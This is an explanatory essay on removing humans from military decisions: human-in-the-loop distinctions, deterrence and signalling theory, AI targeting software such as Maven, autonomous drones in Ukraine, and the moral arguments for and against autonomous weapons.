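# Why states take humans out of military decisions, and what humans still do in deterrence

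## Where humans sit in military decisions and how deterrence works

Armed forces have long used machines to aim and deliver weapons. They now also use software to find targets, rank them and propose plans, and a few weapons choose what to hit without human approval. Armed forces exist in large part to deter, which means persuading an opponent not to act by threatening punishment or making the act look likely to fail. For most of its history, deterrence took place between people, with leaders on each side guessing what the other side's leaders would do. Strategists now disagree about what happens to it as machines take over parts of the work. This section introduces the terms needed to follow that disagreement, first for the place of people in a military decision and then for what makes a threat believable.

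### One attack, stage by stage

A military attack has five stages, often called the kill chain: detect an object, identify it, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the damage. Machines can do some of the work at each stage, and three phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before it happens. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, once the machine is switched on, it selects and attacks targets and no person can step in.

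| Stage | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software flags the shapes; an operator looks at the video | Software searches; an operator follows it on a screen | Software searches an area that a commander fixed before launch |
| Identify | Software suggests "tank"; the operator confirms or rejects | Software labels the shapes; the operator can overrule it | The software's label stands |
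| Decide | The operator picks these tanks and approves the attack | The machine picks them; the operator has a short time to object | The machine picks them |
| Strike | The munition steers itself to the tank the operator picked | The munition attacks unless the operator aborts | The munition attacks |
| Assess | The operator judges the damage and whether to fire again | The machine may attack again unless the operator stops it | People learn the result afterwards, if at all |

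Most of the difference lies in the "decide" row. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) draws its line there too. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but it may find, track, identify and rank objects, time the shot and home in on its own. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, "in the loop" roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. "On the loop" comes closest to what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised weapons, which it counts as a kind of autonomous weapon.

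The line is less clear in practice than on paper. An operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single target. The Pentagon's examples are a particular tank formation or flight of aircraft; every tank of a given model would be too broad. But Just Security describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those tanks.

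A weapon's technical capability also doesn't determine its operator's role. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone, which can run a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly search for a target and dive onto it with no operator. Israel has had a similar weapon since the early 1990s, the Harpy, which hunts radar transmitters by itself.

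Even when humans are out of the loop, a person still chooses to launch the weapon and sets where it searches and for what. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) explains that the surroundings trigger such a weapon, so its user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. It describes the effect as distance between the human decision and its consequences. The remedies it proposes include supervising the weapon, restricting the weapon itself (such as to radar targets and two hours of operation), and restricting where it is used (such as to a stretch of sea with no civilian ships).

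Official statements often omit these distinctions. A US defence official told NOTUS that under the 2023 directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive is looser than that, requiring designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. Weapons that select their own targets also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire too fast or too heavy for people to handle. President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on June 5, 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

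### Four different people to remove

"Taking humans out" of war covers at least four changes: removing soldiers from the battlefield, operators from the decision to fire, analysts from target selection, and leaders from the decision to escalate. A state can make any one of these changes without the others.

A remotely piloted drone takes the soldier off the battlefield, but a human operator still decides when to fire. Much current spending aims to take soldiers off the battlefield. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of November 30, 2026 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The memo describes the mission in terms of cheap unmanned forces in large numbers,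 which would keep soldiers off the battlefield but leaves open whether people or machines pick the targets.

The reverse also happens. A warship may carry an automatic gun that shoots down missiles faster than any sailor could react. No operator fires the gun, but the whole crew is still aboard and in danger.

Replacing the analyst is less visible, because the weapons don't have to change. Decision-support systems are software that finds targets, assesses situations or proposes options for a person to approve. The best-known American one is Palantir's Maven, which the US military was using in every combatant command by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved a new targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, as Amoussou reported in *USA : le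 Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), drawing on documents that Bloomberg had seen. A pilot may still fly the aircraft and an officer may still sign the order, but the officer may not really be deciding anything. People are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) is more reassuring, arguing that human judgment stayed central to targeting in the 2026 war against Iran, though AI changed how people exercised it.

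The last role is that of the leader who decides whether to escalate a conflict. The gravest such decision is whether to use nuclear weapons, which American legislators have treated separately. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association notes that the draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. The bill would therefore not reserve that part of the analyst's work for humans.

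The four are separate in principle but can interfere with one another. An automatic weapon on the border could fire the first shot without the president's knowledge, even if the president keeps every formal power over war and peace.

### What makes a threat work

Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return: invade, and we will destroy your refineries. Deterrence by denial makes the invasion itself look hopeless, with mines on the beaches and missiles behind them. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, takes over a standard definition on which the deterrer persuades an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. As a rough sum, the opponent attacks if

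pB > C + qL

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, B the value of success, C the cost of attacking, q the chance that the defender carries out its threat, and L the loss the attacker would then suffer. Denial lowers p and raises C. Punishment works through q and L together. If success is worth 100, the chance of it is 60 per cent, the attack costs 20 and the punishment would cost 200, then any q above one in five is enough to deter. This is why a terrible threat can work even when it is hard to believe.

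A threat needs capability, credibility and communication because each affects the opponent's calculation. Capability is the power to inflict L or to hold p down. Credibility is q, how likely the opponent thinks the defender is to carry out the threat. Communication matters because the opponent relies on its own estimate of every quantity, so a weapon it has never heard of does not affect the calculation.

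Compellence aims to make an opponent do something, such as leave an occupied island or stop a bombardment. It is harder than deterrence because a state that deters can set a limit and wait, whereas a state that compels usually has to set a deadline, and its opponent has to give way visibly. Sacks observes that American commanders distinguish the two ideas while Chinese military writers tend to blend them, which gives the two countries another way to misread each other.

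The hardest term in the sum to estimate is q, because it depends on resolve, a state's willingness to accept losses and risks over the matter in dispute, which nobody outside the government can observe directly. The government can announce that it will fight, but a state that would back down has the same reason to say so, as Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026) note in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*. Economists call such statements cheap talk. A state gives up nothing by making them, so a bluffer can make the same ones.

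In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon set out two ways around this, which he called sinking costs and tying hands. A state sinks costs when it signals resolve by spending resources now that it can't recover, whatever happens later. Similarly, someone who flies across a continent for a one-hour meeting shows how much the deal matters, because the fare is spent whether or not anyone signs. States sink costs by mobilising troops or putting bombers on alert. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the bomber force's alert was using up large amounts of spare parts, and that Moscow would notice at once if the United States relaxed it.

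Tying hands means setting up a penalty for backing down later, or making it impossible to back down. A smoker who bets a friend $500 that she will quit loses the money only if she fails. A president who promises on television to defend an ally is in a similar position, because voters may punish a retreat. Fearon calls that penalty "audience costs."

An invented example shows how differently the two work. A state holds an island that is worth 100 to it if the state is resolved and 40 if it is unresolved. In a war, the state would suffer damage worth 30 and have an even chance of keeping the island, so fighting is worth 20 to the resolved state and minus 10 to the unresolved one. Giving up the island is worth zero. The rival attacks only if it thinks the state will give way.

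- With words alone, both kinds of state promise to fight, and the rival learns nothing.
- Now let the state spend 45 on a mobilisation. If that keeps the rival away, a resolved state comes out with 55, better than the 20 it would get from a war. A bluffer would come out with minus 5, worse than simply giving up the island. Only the resolved state pays, so the payment carries information.
- Suppose instead that the state makes a public pledge, and that breaking it would cost 15. An unresolved state under attack now loses 15 by retreating and 10 by fighting, so it fights. The pledge has turned a bluff into a real threat, and if the rival stays at home it has cost nothing.

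In Fearon's model, states do better on average by tying their hands than by spending money on mobilisation. But if the rival attacks anyway, a state that has tied its hands fights a war it would otherwise have avoided by conceding. Spending on mobilisation does not commit the state to fight, because the money is gone whether it fights or concedes. Sawada and colleagues read the research as showing that audience costs exist, but find weaker evidence that they are usually large enough to bind a government.

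States tend to combine Fearon's two kinds of signal. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the east of the alliance, which was expensive. Its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, also declared publicly that an attack on one member would "trigger the full response from the whole Alliance", which made a later retreat embarrassing. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two categories to Fearon's: costs that the signaller incurs in instalments and costs that it can later reduce. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made threats more believable when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low.

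Both of Fearon's devices are relevant to automation. A machine that retaliates by itself would be a very literal way of tying hands. But a robot garrison may be a weaker signal than a tripwire force, which is a small group of troops whose deaths in an attack would probably bring their state into the war.

### The ladder

Deterrence continues after shooting starts. Strategists often picture a conflict as a ladder whose rungs are thresholds, such as the first shot, the first deaths, the first strike on an opponent's home territory, and the first nuclear weapon. At each rung, both sides try to deter the next step up. Each needs some idea of where the other places the thresholds, and they may disagree. A government that sinks an unmanned patrol boat may believe it has stayed below the threshold of first deaths, while the boat's owner sees an attack on its navy.

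Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows more intense or wider although neither side decided that it should. This can happen when one side takes a deliberate action and the other treats it as more serious than the side that took it expected, as with the patrol boat. Sacks uses the term only for such cases, and uses "accidental escalation" when nobody intended the triggering event, as when a weapon malfunctions.

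### Where the positions part

Many officers and officials want fewer people in combat and targeting because machines react faster, can be cheap enough to field in large numbers, and leave no families to notify. Some add a moral claim, that a state able to spare its soldiers ought to. A bolder argument concerns threats: an opponent will believe in retaliation that no frightened leader can call off. Against all this stands the view that deterrence is a relation between people, who signal, read intentions, hold back and sometimes climb down, and that automation can disrupt each of these. Five questions divide the two camps:

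1. Does a threat still deter when carrying it out puts no soldier's life at risk?
2. Can rivals read each other's intentions through automated forces?
3. Do AI models escalate more readily than human decision-makers?
4. Does the human who approves a machine's proposal really make the decision?
5. Can rival states agree to keep humans in charge, and could either check that the other had done so?

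## Why armed forces want fewer humans in combat and targeting

Officers who want to take people out of combat and targeting mostly give practical reasons. A person reacts too slowly to stop some missiles and can't look at everything that sensors record. A pilot loses control of a drone when the enemy jams its radio link. Recruits are scarce in many countries, and those who serve may run away or refuse an order. They cite speed and jamming as reasons to remove the operator who approves each shot, the volume of data as a reason to remove the analyst, and the shortage of recruits as a reason to remove the soldier at the front.

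### Speed

Missile defence is the least disputed case. The American Patriot system, which 19 countries own, and Aegis, which controls weapons on US Navy ships, have modes with different levels of autonomy in firing. In some modes such a system fires without an operator's approval, and the operator can only call off the shot. Deveraux (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, explains that this is because the time between detecting an incoming missile and hitting it "may be measured in seconds".

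Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ship's radar first detects a low-flying missile as it comes over the horizon, 27 kilometres away. At 900 metres a second, the missile will hit in 30 seconds. The ship's interceptor flies at the same speed, so if it launches immediately, the two meet halfway, 13.5 kilometres from the ship. Each second of delay brings that point 450 metres closer. If the captain wants the interception at least 9 kilometres out, to leave room for a second shot, the crew has 10 seconds to confirm the track, judge it hostile and launch. If the radar and launcher take six of those seconds, a person has four seconds to decide, or one second per missile if four arrive together. If the missile flew at 300 metres a second and the interceptor's speed stayed the same, the crew would have 50 seconds to launch.

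An operator with four seconds to decide can do little except agree with the system. Deveraux therefore places the human decision earlier, when a commander switches on the automatic mode and sets its limits. Armed forces have accepted this arrangement for decades, even though automatic defences have killed friendly troops and civilians in several well-known incidents.

Deveraux expects analysts to make the same argument for offensive weapons as battles speed up. The argument is weaker for offence, because an attacker can usually choose when to strike, while a ship under fire cannot choose when to respond. It becomes stronger if the enemy automates first. Mandle, a researcher at the US Army War College, argues that autonomous drone swarms would move too fast for any defence that people control, so only states with their own swarms could fight them. Each side would then have a reason to automate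 as the other got faster, and it is uncertain whether rivals could halt such a race.

Some defences, however, are automated to cope with the number of attacks rather than their speed. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95 per cent of the process of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. A propeller-driven Shahed flies at under 200 kilometres an hour, which gives a pilot time to react, but Russia sends so many of them, and there are few good interceptor pilots.

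### Volume

Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of the company's imagery. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington.

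To deal with the backlog, Maven, the American targeting software, gathers drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models search the video and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and an analyst checks each detection. The software then uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or guns that could hit the target, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. Before Maven, staff moved each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting the data, which left 18 minutes of a ten-hour shift for analysis.

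The best-known measure of the gain comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran to develop the system. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the one that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. However, the corps was shooting at practice targets, and the study draws on interviews with the unit and its contractors and leaves out operational details. Much of the saving may also come from ordinary software introduced with the AI, such as a shared map and digital forms.

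Army leaders now hope that firing units can make a thousand good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Maven had its largest trial in the 2026 war against Iran. In the first 24 hours, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS thinks was possible before. An unnamed official credits large language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 after a month. But Iran was still hitting American forces in late November, and few ships were getting through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven makes targets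 easier to find and hit, but a government can't use it to learn whether hitting them will make the opponent give in.

### Jamming

Most attack drones at the front in Ukraine are small aircraft that a pilot flies remotely, using video from an onboard camera. Both armies jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and the link tends to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. A drone that loses the link there must either finish the attack on its own or crash.

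The usual solution is to let the pilot pick the target while the link still works. The drone's computer then locks on to the target's image and steers toward it. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the extra guidance, Mex said, "we simply could not hit it."

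A drone has to lock on to its target before jamming cuts it off from its pilot. If a jammer reaches 500 metres, a drone that locks on at a kilometre will already have its target when it loses contact, but one that locks on at 300 metres will not. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range at which the software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone flies the last kilometre in 36 seconds. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* gives a shorter distance for 2026, the final several hundred metres.

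CSIS also estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A unit that used to need five to ten drones for each hit would now need fewer than two. This estimate is generous, since precision is not very high and commanders often accept a hit within a "reasonable radius". Even so, a gain of that size explains why the technology has spread. In November 2025 Reuters counted dozens of Ukrainian systems, some installed in thousands of drones, though Russia and Ukraine were each making several million drones a year. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for those that strike further behind the front. Jamming also blocks the satellite navigation that long-range drones use. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its AI-equipped drones compare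 the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026).

A drone that locks on to a target its pilot chose still has a human in the loop. Russia's Tyuvik, which went into serial production in 2025, works this way, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. But if jamming reaches far enough to cut the link before the pilot can see a target, the drone has to find one itself.

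Ukrainians have reportedly tried once to attack with drones that had no link to an operator. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, retells drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of ten such quadcopters flying toward Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said of such a drone. Operators who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. His account is the only evidence so far. Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the last stage of an interception. Russia has also developed designs that can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, and on December 2,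 2026 it attacked Kyiv with drones that guide themselves.

An army can still use pilots despite jamming if its drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and gives the enemy no signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that such drones now make up 70 per cent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But the cable adds weight, can snag and limits range, so it suits the front line better than strikes on a refinery 1,000 kilometres away. For distant targets, Ukraine seems to use pilots selectively. According to a Russian security source quoted by the state agency Tass and cited by Janes, most of the Ukrainian drones striking Russia fly programmed routes, while some of those sent against the most valuable targets stay under active control.

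Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, also finds the argument from jamming persuasive but not decisive. *Navigating the Minefield* argues that autonomous weapons appeal most where communications fail, but that the risks there are also substantial. Bell would permit only limited responses in those conditions, under strict rules programmed in advance.

### Manpower and cost

Ukraine's army is running out of infantry. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) found that front-line units often had 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they should have, and some had 30 per cent. In places, no more than a dozen fighters held five to ten kilometres of front. Analysts put the total shortfall at 300,000 people. Drones, ground robots, minefields and artillery now do much of what infantry used to do. The defence ministry counts more than 203,000 supply and evacuation trips by ground robots in 2026, according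 to *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (UNITED24 Media). *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister until this year, says drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes and wants an "Army of Robots".

Countries at peace are also short of soldiers. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to 450,000 in 2025, because the country has fewer young men to conscript. It already keeps autonomous sentry guns along its border with North Korea.

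In *Empowering the Edge*, Hinote and Ryan, two retired generals, one American and one Australian, make a separate argument about cost. They argue that the United States and its allies place a high value on each soldier's life, so they built ever more expensive ships, tanks and aircraft to protect their people, and could therefore afford fewer of them. Leaders then became reluctant to risk this equipment in battle, which the generals believe weakens deterrence. Meanwhile, rivals spent two decades building cheaper missiles and sensors to destroy it. Cheap drones avoid this problem because their owner can afford to lose them.

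American planners most want to use such a force in the Taiwan Strait. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, spoke of turning the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would hold up a Chinese invasion for a month while other forces arrived. This would be deterrence by denial at a low price. Suppose the defender launches 1,000 drones at $50,000 each, or $50 million in all. If the invasion fleet fires a $1 million interceptor at every drone and stops nine in ten, it spends $1 billion and 100 drones still get through. If it fires fewer interceptors, more drones get through. Hinote and Ryan describe the same dilemma without the numbers, and add that the attacker knows more waves are coming.

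The arithmetic is less favourable in practice. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, well beyond the range of most of the small drones used in Ukraine, and drones with longer range cost more. China also makes more small drones than any other country and could impose the same unfavourable exchange on Taiwan's defenders. And if each drone needs its own pilot, a thousand drones need a thousand pilots, all with working radio links. So an army that buys drones to save on soldiers soon has a reason to automate the flying, and perhaps the choice of targets.

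Cheap hardware also helps explain why this is happening now. In the 1980s, the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly over the horizon and search for a ship by itself, but it never fired one at an enemy. Paul Scharre, a historian of these weapons whom Deveraux cites, argues that commanders hesitate to launch such an expensive missile without knowing where the target is. Deveraux thinks that cheap drones and better recognition software have made such launches worthwhile. But cost wasn't the only obstacle. The Pentagon successfully tested a smaller hunting weapon, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, but never fielded it because its leaders feared that it would hit the wrong things, a fear that a lower price doesn't remove.

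### Control over one's own forces

Commanders also want forces they can rely on. American planning documents have recommended machines for "dull, dirty, or dangerous" work since 2005, partly because machines stay alert for longer than people do. Machines also don't desert, whereas Fedorov said in January 2026 that about 200,000 Ukrainian soldiers were absent without leave and about two million men were evading mobilisation.

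In China the concern extends to officers. Chinese military newspapers have complained for years that some commanders can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. They call these failings the "five incapables", a phrase whose frequent use was highlighted by Dennis Blasko, a former US Army attaché in Beijing. Software that proposes plans could help such officers, and the American analyst Elsa Kania has suggested that China may rely on it partly for that reason. But a commander who can't judge a situation may also struggle to judge the software's proposals. The Communist Party also has reason to distrust weapons that act alone, because it insists on absolute control of the army.

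A more troubling motive is the wish for forces that cannot disobey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into Beijing to enforce martial law. The party replaced and imprisoned him, and the army went in without him. Two years later in Moscow, elite units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that a dictator with autonomous weapons could use them against the population without fearing that troops would change sides. No government gives this as its reason for buying such weapons, and the evidence for the motive is mostly historical cases that show how much depended on soldiers' refusal.

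Machines would not make a ruler entirely safe. Whoever can change an automated force's software can control the force, and that may be a hacker or a faction in the capital. For that reason, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires safeguards against hacking.

A supplier can also refuse a military demand, much as an officer can refuse an order. In 2026 Anthropic, whose Claude models were used in Maven, rejected the Pentagon's demand that it allow "any lawful use" of them. The company wanted to keep its ban on using them in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic went to court. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research, said that the department would never again depend on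 a single AI company.

### Doctrine and budgets

Governments are acting on these arguments. In March 2026 the US deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Maven a permanent programme, aiming to make AI-enabled decisions the "cornerstone" of how the forces link sensors to commanders. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for 2027 for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. An earlier programme, Replicator, began in 2023 and aimed to produce thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly. President Volodymyr Zelensky, citing Russian internal documents, said Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Ukraine created a separate military branch for unmanned systems in 2024. China publishes no spending figure for autonomous weapons, but its 2019 defence white paper described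 "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned combat forces.

States differ more in their official positions on human control than in their spending. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* lists the United States, China, Britain, India and Israel among the states that favour keeping a human in the loop, at least in principle, while resisting binding rules. Russia told the United Nations in 2023 that it was not greatly concerned about keeping direct human control. Some Americans want to go further than their government. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mark Milley, formerly America's top military officer, predict that "increasingly autonomous weapons systems and powerful algorithms" will dominate future wars. Schmidt has a commercial interest because he founded a company that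 makes attack drones for Ukraine.

### How much has changed

Mandle thinks the enthusiasts exaggerate: small drones have not changed who wins wars, countermeasures are catching up with them, and the drones still depend on people. The evidence runs to about the end of 2024, when piloted drones reportedly accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of destroyed vehicles and mostly struck vehicles that mines or missiles had already stopped.

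That part of the case now looks out of date. *Дрони стали головною зброєю* (Шподарева, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drone units hit more than 800,000 verified targets in the first half of 2026, over 90 per cent of all hits. The figures come from Fedorov, the minister responsible for the programme, and a count of hits doesn't show how much each one mattered, but the change since 2024 is too large to dismiss. Mandle's broader point has held up better. Russia copied Ukraine's methods, and after almost five years neither army has won. Hinote and Ryan, who favour drones, also think that they transform war only in combination with digital command systems and networks of sensors. But a stalemate is close to success for a state that hopes to deter by denial, because such a state needs only to convince the attacker that the attack will fail.

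The sceptics also doubt that people are leaving at all. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Many of them may never choose a target, so this growth is consistent with the cell of 20, but it suggests that the military is giving its staff new tools faster than it is dismissing them. In Ukraine, too, drone pilots in cellars some kilometres back, and the people who repair and load the drones, often replace infantrymen. The enemy hunts these crews by tracing their radio signals.

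Fewer people now work on each strike, and those who remain do different work. An analyst who used to search video for a tank now checks whether the software has correctly identified one. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* therefore argues that analysts need to know when to question the software. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) similarly holds that AI targeting has not reduced the need for human judgment. Exercising that judgment takes time, although the software's main attraction is its speed.

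## The moral case for fewer humans in combat, and its critics

Speed, volume, jamming and a shortage of recruits are practical reasons for using machines. Some philosophers and engineers add moral reasons. One is that a state should not endanger its own soldiers unnecessarily. Another is that machines might kill civilians and prisoners less often than soldiers do. The duty to protect soldiers does not by itself justify letting a machine choose targets, because a remotely piloted drone already keeps them out of danger.

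### The duty to spare soldiers

In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armed forces sometimes have a duty to use drones. The argument rests on a "principle of unnecessary risk", which Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. In outline:

1. A commander who orders a soldier to achieve a good goal must not expose the soldier to a risk of death, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot.
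2. In some just military actions, a drone can do the work of a piloted aircraft with no significant loss of capability.
3. In those actions, therefore, the armed forces must send the drone.

A fire chief who can put out a warehouse fire from the street has the same reason not to send a crew inside. The principle covers only just actions, so an aggressor can't appeal to it, and the safer method must not be unjust or make the world worse. Within those limits, Strawser sees little new in drones. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes him describing them as "an extension of a long historical trajectory" of moving soldiers further from their enemies.

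Some critics reply that killing in war is honourable only if the killer also risks death. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller answers in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that this standard would condemn snipers and high-altitude bombers too. It would also require a state to let its soldiers die to keep a fight fair, and few officers think they owe the enemy a fair fight.

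The case for autonomous weapons is harder to make than the case for drones. A drone pilot in Nevada is already about as safe as anyone can be in a war, so giving the pilot's decisions to a machine saves no soldier's life. Strawser himself thinks the moral objections to autonomous weapons outweigh the principle. The philosopher Erich Riesen disagrees in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), and widens the principle to cover psychological harm and guilt as well as death. He argues that if an autonomous weapon complied with the laws of war as well as human-controlled weapons do on average, a state fighting a just war should use it, because fewer people would have to live with having killed someone.

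The evidence on psychological harm is mixed. Heller cites several studies that found far less post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. But one study found that pilots of crewed aircraft had even fewer symptoms than drone operators, and another found no relevant differences.

Riesen's claim about guilt is more doubtful. Riesen treats blame like pain, so one unit each for a hundred people is better than a hundred units for one person. Designers, testers and regulators should therefore share the blame for a wrongful death, rather than a young pilot bearing it all. But people are careful partly because they expect to answer for the result. Riesen replies that a machine behaves the same way however people divide the blame. This is true, but the engineers who test the machine and the officer who launches it may behave differently.

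Strawser's principle gives more support to autonomous weapons where remote control is dangerous or impossible. Ukraine's drone pilots, for example, would be harder to find if their drones needed no radio link. Where jamming cuts the link, a commander may have to choose between sending a soldier and an autonomous machine. The principle favours the machine if it would fight as well and as lawfully as the soldier.

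### Whether a machine would obey the laws of war better

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers break those laws partly out of fear, anger and the wish to survive, and engineers can build machines without these. Even an imperfect machine would reduce civilian deaths if it broke the law less often than soldiers in the same position.

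Suppose a car drives toward a checkpoint and doesn't slow down. It may be carrying a bomb, or the driver may be lost. A soldier who waits until the car reaches the barrier will die if there is a bomb, and so may well shoot while the car is still 50 metres away. A commander can order a robot to wait, because the worst result is the loss of the robot.

Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors and to combine information faster. They need not share the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working alongside soldiers could record and report crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

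Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq:

- About 10 per cent said they had mistreated civilians by damaging property, or by hitting or kicking someone, when it wasn't necessary.
- Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that civilians deserved to be treated with dignity and respect.
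- Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information.
- 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all civilians as insurgents.
- 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. Losing a team member also made violations more likely.

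These results support Arkin's claim that anger makes soldiers behave worse, but they are weaker evidence for giving soldiers' decisions to machines. Most of the questions were about attitudes, and troops mainly admitted to hitting people and damaging property, whereas an autonomous weapon would decide whom to shoot. Many atrocities also begin with a leader's policy. Arkin's list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes ethnic cleansing and collective punishment, and a commander could use a machine for either purpose. Arkin also had no results from machines in combat. He described his laboratory's designs as very preliminary and said it was too early to tell whether they would succeed.

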